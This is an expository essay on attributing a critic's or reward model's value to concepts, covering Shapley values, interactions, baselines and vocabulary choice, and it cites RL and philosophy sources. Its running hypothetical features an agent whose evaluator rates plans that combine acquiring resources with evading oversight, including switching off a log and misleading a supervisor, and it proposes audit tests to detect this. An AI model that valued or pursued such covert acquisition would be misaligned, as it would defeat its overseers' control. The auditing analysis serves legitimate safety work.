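
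The first experiment used a simulated grid with a known reward. The reward is −1 near an object of one colour, but +1 if an object of a second colour is also near. Elsewhere it is 0. The interaction is therefore 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2, and the first colour's effect on the reward changes sign, as it does for evading oversight. On a large grid with 50 objects, policies based on the hyperbolic rewards came closer to the best possible policy than those based on additive rewards or a neural network.

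The second test used the recorded paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. The features were a visitor's distances to 13 exhibits and two coordinates for position. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, Rusu and colleagues set both distances to high (0.9) or low (0.1), kept the other features at their medians, and calculated

R(high, high) − R(high, low) − R(low, high) + R(low, low)

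This is the pairwise interaction from the value table, applied to features that come in degrees. They compared it with whether visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close to the other. For the hyperbolic model that predicted the paths best, the correlation was 0.52. Because the 78 pairs come from only 13 exhibits, they tested the correlation by shuffling the exhibit labels 10,000 times, which gave a p-value of 0.0026. Controlling for the physical distance between exhibits left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.54.

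This is weaker evidence of joint value than it may seem. The linear and Euclidean models could not have found an interaction, and the hyperbolic model has interactions built into its formula. Only the neural network was free to learn either kind of reward. For the pair of exhibits that the paper plots, its reward was close to additive, and its interactions had a correlation of only 0.21 with visitors' behaviour, which was not significant. (It had 1,601 parameters and only 18 training paths, so it may have had too little data.)

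The comparison with behaviour is imperfect because people can visit two exhibits on the same trip without valuing the combination. The probe also uses some impossible states. A visitor's position determines all 13 distances, so changing two of them freely while holding the rest fixed often gives a set of distances that matches no position in the room.

### A quadratic value model for a taxi

In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit an interpretable formula to the value estimates of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural-network method for reinforcement learning. The agent drives a taxi on a small grid, where it picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The formula uses 19 features, including the taxi's row and column and whether the passenger is in the taxi. One version is linear, and the other is quadratic, with a weight for every pair of features. During training, the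 agent gets extra reward for moving to states with higher fitted values.

| Agent | Runs that learned the task | Training epochs to reach an average reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 8 of 10 | 718 |
| With the linear formula | 10 of 10 | 736 |
| With the quadratic formula | 9 of 10 | 660 |

The epoch counts leave out the two highest and two lowest runs. The quadratic version learned fastest, and its weights were consistently high for pairs that include "passenger in the taxi". Kim and colleagues conclude that having the passenger on board is central to the agent's policy.

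But the study doesn't compare how well the two formulas fit the agent's value estimates, which would be the direct test of whether interactions are necessary. The differences in learning are also small given only ten runs.

The individual weights are hard to interpret as well. The taxi is always in exactly one of five rows, so an analyst can add 1 to the combined weight of "passenger in the taxi" with each row, and subtract 1 from the weight of "passenger in the taxi" alone, without changing any estimate. A high interaction weight may therefore include some of the value of having a passenger in any row. Comparing the estimates for four real states, with the taxi in each of two rows and the passenger either waiting or on board, avoids this ambiguity because the added and subtracted amounts cancel.

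### Joint credit in search agents

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) provides a more complete example, although it measures gains in accuracy, not value estimates. It examines which skills improve when reinforcement learning makes a language-model search agent better at answering questions. The study divided the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. It assigned each role to either the trained model or its untrained predecessor, and measured all 16 possible assignments on the same 1,000 questions. The untrained model is the baseline, since it performs every role that the trained model doesn't.

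For the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on a set of questions called NQ, training raised accuracy from 12.6% to 44.2%, a gain of 31.6 points. The first two columns below come from the study, and the third follows from its dividends:

| Role | Gain when only this role is trained | Shapley value | Loss when only this role is untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 10.3 | 25.7 |
| Decision | −2.5 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
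| Query | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Answer | 7.0 | 10.8 | 17.8 |

Trained reasoning adds almost nothing by itself, yet the agent loses most of its gain without it. Its Shapley value of 10.3 consists of 0.1 points of its own, 5.7 from pairs, 3.8 from triples and 0.7 from all four roles together. The largest pair dividend is 8.8, for reasoning and decision:

| Roles taken from the trained model | Accuracy |
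|---|---|
| Neither | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 12.7% |
| Decision | 10.1% |
| Both | 19.0% |

Trained decisions lower accuracy by 2.5 points with untrained reasoning and raise it by 6.3 points with trained reasoning. This resembles the sign reversal in the invented example, but the evidence that trained decisions lower accuracy with untrained reasoning is limited. Chandradevan and colleagues estimate that each accuracy varies randomly by about one point, and on a second set of questions trained decisions alone lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. The evidence for the interaction is stronger, since it was 5.4 points on the second set. If the errors are independent, the typical error is about two points for a pair's dividend and about four for the dividend of all four roles, so the four-role dividend of 2.8 points may be noise.

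Other models have different patterns. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the four separate gains on NQ add up to 34.6 points, but the total gain is 19.5. The roles in that model are largely substitutes, with dividends of −8.9 for reasoning with answer and −7.3 for decision with answer.

### Testing a suspected pair in a critic

None of these studies shows an interaction between resources and evading oversight in a real value estimate, and the IR3 scorecard, which lists contributions to a reconstructed reward, came without a test for interactions. But an auditor who suspects this particular pair doesn't have to search a million subsets. Four evaluations give the pair's interaction in one context: the plan with both concepts, with R only, with E only and with neither. A single context isn't enough, because other concepts may change the result. A fuller test has these steps:

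1. Write a varied set of contexts, with both short and long plans.
2. For each context, write four versions that differ only in R and E. For a reward model, keep the prompt the same in all four.
3. Have the critic score the versions, and calculate the interaction and the effect of E with and without R.
4. Average the interactions over the n contexts and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error.
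5. Repeat the test on new contexts, along with a control pair that should not interact.

Suppose eight contexts give interactions of 6.1, 5.2, 6.8, 4.9, 7.3, 5.5, 6.4 and 5.8. The average is 6.0, the standard deviation is 0.81 and the standard error is 0.29. With so few contexts, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on each side of the average, from 5.3 to 6.7. Many critics give the same score every time they evaluate the same text, so this interval describes the variation between contexts. The interval applies only to contexts like those in the sample.

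The auditor should also look at the individual results, since interactions of opposite sign cancel in the average.

New contexts are especially important if the pair came from a search. Among 190 pairs with no interaction, about nine or ten would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, dealt with this problem in a study of a robot controller on 30 tasks. They divided each task into phases and treated each type of input in each phase as a separate block, which they could keep or replace. The wrist camera's image during the first phase, for example, is one block. For every two blocks from different phases, they measured the interaction in 32 contexts, each with a random selection of the other blocks kept and the rest replaced. They then selected the most extreme pairs and some near zero, and measured those again in 32 new contexts:

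| Group in the first measurement | Average interaction in new contexts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.182 | 0.136 to 0.226 |
| Negative | −0.066 | −0.106 to −0.029 |
| Near zero | 0.006 | −0.009 to 0.021 |

These numbers are differences in the robot's success rate, not a critic's scores, but the same design would work for a critic. Two rounds of 32 contexts would take 256 evaluations per pair.

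Plans with a concept removed can be unlike anything in the critic's training data. If every training plan that evaded oversight also acquired resources, the score for E alone is an extrapolation. The calculated interaction would still describe how the critic responds to those four texts, but it might depend heavily on how the auditor wrote the unusual ones. Kim and Park checked for a similar problem by replacing inputs with an average, a grey image, a blurred image or noise. Rankings of single inputs correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 across these methods. Kim and Park rely more on the rankings than on the exact scores, which depend on the replacement and may reflect unfamiliar inputs. For a written plan, the auditor could compare a version that doesn't mention oversight with one that states that the agent stays under supervision. If the interaction changes sign between them, the test has not established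 whether it is positive or negative.

In a simulated environment, the auditor can also have an agent carry out the four plans, then compare the actual returns with the critic's scores. If the returns have the same interaction as the scores, the critic has learned something true about the environment. If they don't, the critic is wrong about at least one of the plans, but an agent that relies on the critic may still choose the plan with both concepts.

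## Whether "which concept made this plan attractive" has one answer

An auditor who has tested the critic may be confident that resources (R) and evading oversight (E) have an interaction of 6, but still not know how much of the full plan's value of 8 comes from E. E's standalone contribution is −1, its share under the equal surplus rule is 1, its Shapley value is 2 and its removal contribution is 5. All four numbers are calculated correctly, so measuring more carefully won't show which one is right.

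### The argument against a unique share

The argument that no number is the right one has three steps:

1. The plan's value includes a joint part of 6 that belongs to R and E together.
2. Nothing in the value table divides this part between them.
3. Any division therefore comes from a rule that the person asking brings along.

Given a vocabulary and a baseline, it is hard to deny that the 6 points depend on both concepts. But there are several ways to describe the dependence:

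| Description of the plan with R and E | R | E | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The separate values stay fixed and the pair adds more | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Resources make evasion valuable | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Evasion makes resources valuable | 7 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

The descriptions agree about the value of every plan. For example, if resources make evasion valuable, evasion is worth −1 without them and 5 with them, which matches the value table. The table therefore gives no basis for crediting the extra 6 points to either E or R alone. Only the description that credits the pair avoids choosing between them.

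Nothing in the table divides the joint part between R and E, because the two are interchangeable in it and so there is no reason to give one more than the other. This symmetry shows that any shares must be equal, but not that there are shares. Two parallel lines are also interchangeable, for example, and neither has half of the parallelism. Symmetry alone therefore does not justify giving R and E 3 each, as a defender of the Shapley value would argue it does.

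The rest of the table is less symmetrical, so one could try using it to divide the joint part, for instance by giving R and E shares in proportion to their separate values. Here those values are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the proportions are undefined. Even in a table where this rule works, one would still have to choose between it and equal shares.

The last step is the easiest to dispute, because some facts outside the table could also divide the joint part. If resources cause evasion, averaging only over orders in which causes enter before their effects gives E all 6 joint points. If the evaluator's formula for partly present concepts contains 6r²e, integrated gradients gives R 4 of those points and E 2. The asker doesn't invent such facts but does decide which of them should determine credit, and different facts can divide the joint part differently for the same evaluator.

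A vocabulary and a baseline determine the value table, every dividend and every difference between two plans. They also determine the task's contribution (A), because A adds 2 in every context. They leave open only how much of the joint part belongs to R and how much to E.

### Changing the baseline

The joint part itself can disappear when the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers:

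f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

Sarpong and Commey explain the output of a function that equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either input is 0. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), the Shapley value and integrated gradients both assign 1/2 to each input. If the baseline is (1, 0), the first input doesn't change, so integrated gradients assigns it 0 and assigns 1 to the second. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid because each compares the output with a different baseline.

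The same thing happens in the invented example. These are the Shapley values of the full plan from three baselines, all without the task:

| Baseline | Its value | Points to divide | A | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resources, under supervision | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Resources, under supervision | 1 | 7 | 2 | – | 5 |
| No resources, already evading | −1 | 9 | 2 | 7 | – |

With either of the lower two baselines, one member of the pair is part of the background, so there is no joint effect left to divide. An auditor may have a good reason to prefer one of these baselines. If a company has already given the agent a large budget, it makes more sense to ask what evasion adds to that budget than to imagine an agent with nothing. But that reason comes from the agent's situation, not from the evaluator's scores.

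Sarpong and Commey point out that if the product model's two inputs are always equal in the data, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. An analyst could then handle a missing input by averaging the model's output over the cases that match the known inputs. Suppose both inputs are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. The output averages 1/2 when neither input is known, and it is 1 when either or both are known to be 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, whereas from the baseline (0, 0) it was 1. The inputs change from complements to substitutes, although the model is the same, because "absent" now means averaged over matching cases instead of set to 0.

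Disagreement of this kind is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The qualifier "usually" is needed because a method meant to predict what happens when a concept is removed is wrong if its predictions are wrong, whatever its axioms.

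### Changing the vocabulary

An analyst can also change the answer by splitting a concept in two. Kumar and colleagues show this for a model with a redundant feature, one that always has the same value as another. Suppose the vocabulary lists both "evades oversight" and "avoids supervision", and either entry has the full effect of E by itself. R now enters the plan before both synonyms in a third of all orders, where it adds 1, and after at least one of them in two thirds, where it adds 7. Its Shapley value is

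1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 7 = 5

Each synonym gets 1/2, so evasion gets 1 point in total instead of 2.

Splitting evasion into two necessary halves, such as switching off a log and misleading the supervisor, has the opposite effect. Doing only one has no effect, so R adds 7 only when it enters after both halves, which happens in a third of the orders. It adds 1 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 7 = 3. Each half gets 1.5.

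| Score | E as one concept | Two synonyms | Two necessary halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of R | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley values for evasion, total | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Banzhaf value of R | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf values for evasion, total | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss when all evasion is removed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Banzhaf value keeps evasion's total constant, but R's score changes even more than under the Shapley value. Only the loss from removing a concept altogether is the same in every vocabulary for both evasion and R, since it compares two plans that don't change when the analyst renames their contents.

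Further splits can even change the sign of evasion's total Shapley value. With k synonyms, this value is −1 + 6/(k + 1), which is 0 for five synonyms and about −0.14 for six. With k necessary parts, it is −1 + 6k/(k + 1), which approaches 5 as k grows. An analyst could therefore report that evasion made the plan more attractive, less attractive or neither, without changing the evaluator.

Kumar and colleagues point out a problem for fairness audits when a sensitive feature, such as a person's ethnicity, always matches one that is not sensitive. Two audits of effectively the same function would give different numbers, depending on whether both features count as players.

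Naudot and colleagues describe one possible repair, the Owen value. The analyst puts the concepts into groups. The rule divides the value among the groups as the Shapley value would, then divides each group's score among its members in a similar way. If the two synonyms form a group, that group gets 2, each synonym gets 1, and R keeps its 4 points. This works only if the analyst already knows which concepts belong together. Naudot and colleagues warn that a different grouping defines a different game, so scores from two groupings aren't directly comparable.

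### Equal shares as a fair division

Sometimes a total has to be divided, as when a court must split damages between two defendants whose actions would have been harmless separately. If the shares must add up to the total and depend only on the value table, treating interchangeable parties differently seems unfair. The Shapley axioms formalize this idea and yield a unique rule. This is the best argument for treating R's 4 and E's 2 as the answer.

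Some philosophers and lawyers defend the idea of shares on other grounds. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could apportion liability by comparing causes. He distinguishes several meanings of "one cause was more important than another" and combines two of them in his own proposal. This helps a court that needs a workable standard, but it also suggests that the ordinary statement has no single meaning.

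Fairness is a weaker reason for equal shares when the parties are concepts. Defendants can complain about an unequal share, but concepts such as resources and evasion have no claims against each other. A court can also establish how many defendants there are, whereas the number of concepts depends on the analyst. Listing two synonyms for evasion as separate concepts changes the shares, just as counting one defendant twice under two names would. Equal shares are a reasonable way to distribute a fixed amount among units that are already given, but they don't show how much each concept contributed.

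### Leaving the joint part undivided

Another option is to report the dividends (2 for A, 1 for R, −1 for E and 6 for the pair) without splitting the pair's dividend between its members. A vocabulary and a baseline determine this list uniquely, with no need for a splitting rule.

The philosopher G. E. Moore took a similar view of value itself in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and called the exceptions organic unities. For example, Brown (2020) notes in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone, and that tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. In Moore's account, the parts keep their own value inside the whole, and the whole has a further value "as a whole". For a plan with R and E, this further value is the dividend of 6. Evading oversight would therefore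 still be slightly bad by the agent's estimate, even in the plan it rates highest.

The same scores also fit a description in which evasion itself becomes good when resources are available. Moore's view concerns intrinsic value, the value that something has in itself, and a philosopher may have reasons to prefer it there, but an evaluator's output doesn't provide those reasons. An auditor who reports "−1 for evasion" should therefore explain that this is the value of evasion without resources, not a mild aversion that still restrains the agent in the full plan.

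The list of dividends is also sensitive to synonyms. With two synonyms for evasion, it grows from four nonzero entries to eight. R has a dividend of 6 with each synonym and −6 with both. The −6 only corrects for counting the same effect twice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a strong dislike.

### Asking for a contrast

One can ask why the evaluator prefers this plan to the same plan without E, instead of asking for E's share. The answer is E's removal contribution, 5. Calculating it requires no averaging and no division of the joint part, and the result is the same whether the vocabulary has one word for evasion or ten.

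This is also the kind of question people usually ask. Kumar and colleagues point out that Shapley values can also answer a question of this form, which is why the output was f(x) rather than the average output. But there may be no case with that average output. In the invented example, the eight plans have an average value of 2.5, but no plan is worth 2.5. The agent could, however, carry out the plan without E.

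We still have to specify what replaces evasion in the contrast. This is the same choice of baseline as before, but it is now part of the question, so readers can see what the comparison was.

A contrast isolates a concept only if the two plans differ in that concept alone. Suppose the agent's real alternative was to finish the task under supervision with no extra resources. That plan is worth 2, so the difference is 6, and it comes from R and E together. Asking which of them produced the 6 points brings back the original problem. The best available answer also gives the values of the two intermediate plans, which are 1 without the resources and 3 under supervision. Dropping either concept would therefore have removed most of the gain.

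For substitutes like the bus and the taxi, the auditor similarly has to add a question about the plan without either, because removing just one doesn't lower the plan's estimated value.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

A contrast also holds only in its own context, and people often overlook this when arguing about ethics. Brown retells a case from the philosopher James Rachels in which two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems morally worse. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

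Kagan objects to arguments of this form in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that they rely on the assumption that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum with one term for each factor. If factors interact, killing could be no worse than letting die in Rachels's pair and still be worse in another pair.

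An auditor makes the same mistake by testing evasion only in plans without resources and concluding that it makes every plan less attractive. The contrastive answer of 5 is unique, but it also applies to only one plan, and contrasts in other contexts may give different answers.

Kant's view of happiness, which Brown takes from a paper by the philosopher Graham Oddie, has the same structure. On this view, it is better if a virtuous person is happy, but better if a vicious person is unhappy. Brown's illustrative values are 6 for virtue with happiness, 4 for virtue with unhappiness, 2 for vice with unhappiness and 0 for vice with happiness. Happiness therefore adds 2 for the virtuous and subtracts 2 for the vicious. The question of how much happiness contributes to the world's value has no good answer unless it specifies whose happiness.

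### Causes that interact

The most radical reply is that the question about shares is not a proper question. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), makes this case for genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argues that nobody can say, for the same reason, how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

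The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) starts with a case where it makes sense to ask which cause contributed more. A particle accelerates under gravity and an electrical force, and physics can compare the two because a separate law gives each force. Causes that interact have no such separate amounts. In the invented example, the task is like one of the physical forces, since it adds 2 points whatever else is in the plan. R and E are like bricks and mortar for the 6 points they produce jointly. The question of which contributed more is therefore ill-formed for those 6 points, but not for the task's 2.

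Scientists often try to get around the problem by dividing variation instead. Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, differences in environment, and the interaction between the two. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question, how much of one person's height comes from genes, with a different one whose answer depends on the population.

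A calculation with R and E shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent considers many plans without the task, half of which involve evasion, and resources and evasion occur independently. The same evaluator then produces these results:

| Plans that include resources | Variance from R | Variance from E | Variance from interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 (55%) | 1.00 (14%) | 2.25 (31%) | 7.25 |
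| 90% | 1.44 (20%) | 4.84 (68%) | 0.81 (11%) | 7.09 |

Evasion seems to be a minor factor in one population and the main factor in the other. If only a sixth of the plans included resources, the average effect of evasion would be exactly zero, even though evasion changes the value of every plan. The interaction's share also shrinks when most plans include resources, so an analyst could conclude that adding the concepts' separate effects is good enough.

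Lewontin also notes that, surprisingly, removing a source of variation can increase the total. Suppose that, in the population where half the plans include resources, every plan now involves evasion. The values are then −1 and 6 instead of 0, 1, −1 and 6, and the variance rises from 7.25 to 12.25.

Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. For example, he plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. A few types do badly at every temperature, but most of the curves cross, so which type does best depends on the temperature. He considers such a table impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments.

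Later writers have accepted much of this and disputed the rest. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), Northcott says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserve particular credit in a single case, and argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of their importance in populations too. He extends Lewontin's criticism but proposes another measure of causal strength, so he doesn't reject all such comparisons. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (2006), Taylor complains that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate statistical effects from measurable factors.

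Lewontin's advice is easier to follow for value estimates than it was in genetics. The value table is the counterpart of his norm of reaction, and an analyst can fill it in completely if there are only a few concepts. An auditor can then look up the effect of any intervention in the table and has little need for shares.

### Redescribing what has value

Brown doubts that the dispute about additivity matters much in the first place. He treats value as belonging to propositions, and shows that any values for complete descriptions of the world are the sum of values for suitably chosen parts. For the four plans made from R and E, his method uses four statements about what the plan is not:

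| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| The plan is not the one with neither concept | 2 |
| The plan is not the one with resources only | 1 |
| The plan is not the one with evasion only | 3 |
| The plan is not the one with both concepts | −4 |

The plan with both concepts makes the first three statements true, and 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The plan with resources only makes every statement true except "not the one with resources only", and 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. The sums are also correct for the other two plans.

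Brown thinks such parts have no practical importance because they are incomplete. Nobody can make it true only that a plan is not the one with evasion alone, since the actual plan must then be some other particular plan. "The agent acquires resources" is incomplete in the same way, because the agent must do so either with or without supervision. This explains why a concept has no score until the analyst picks a baseline, which completes the plan. Physical parts are different. A quarter of a painting can hang on a wall by itself, so it makes sense to ask whether the painting is worth more than its quarters.

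Brown considers the objection that working backwards from the wholes is cheating, because the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers add up, and that he finds the explanatory view implausible. But someone who asks which concept made a plan attractive wants an explanation, and an additive formula whose parts are statements like "not the one with evasion only" doesn't provide one.

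The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a more selective approach. Someone who thinks that all they ultimately want is to be rich and to be famous might notice that the value they place on being both isn't the sum of the two separate values. Schwarz would have them conclude that they want something more specific, or that they also care about not being both. On this approach, the agent values covert acquisition, a conjunction concept worth 6, and places small values on resources and evasion.

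"Covert acquisition" would then directly answer the question of which concept made the plan attractive. But any value table becomes additive with enough conjunction concepts, so an auditor can't tell from the table alone whether the critic represents this one. The auditor would need evidence that the critic has an internal feature for covert acquisition. For example, they could look for a feature that responds to new descriptions of hidden resources, and check that removing it eliminates the interaction without changing the separate values of R and E.
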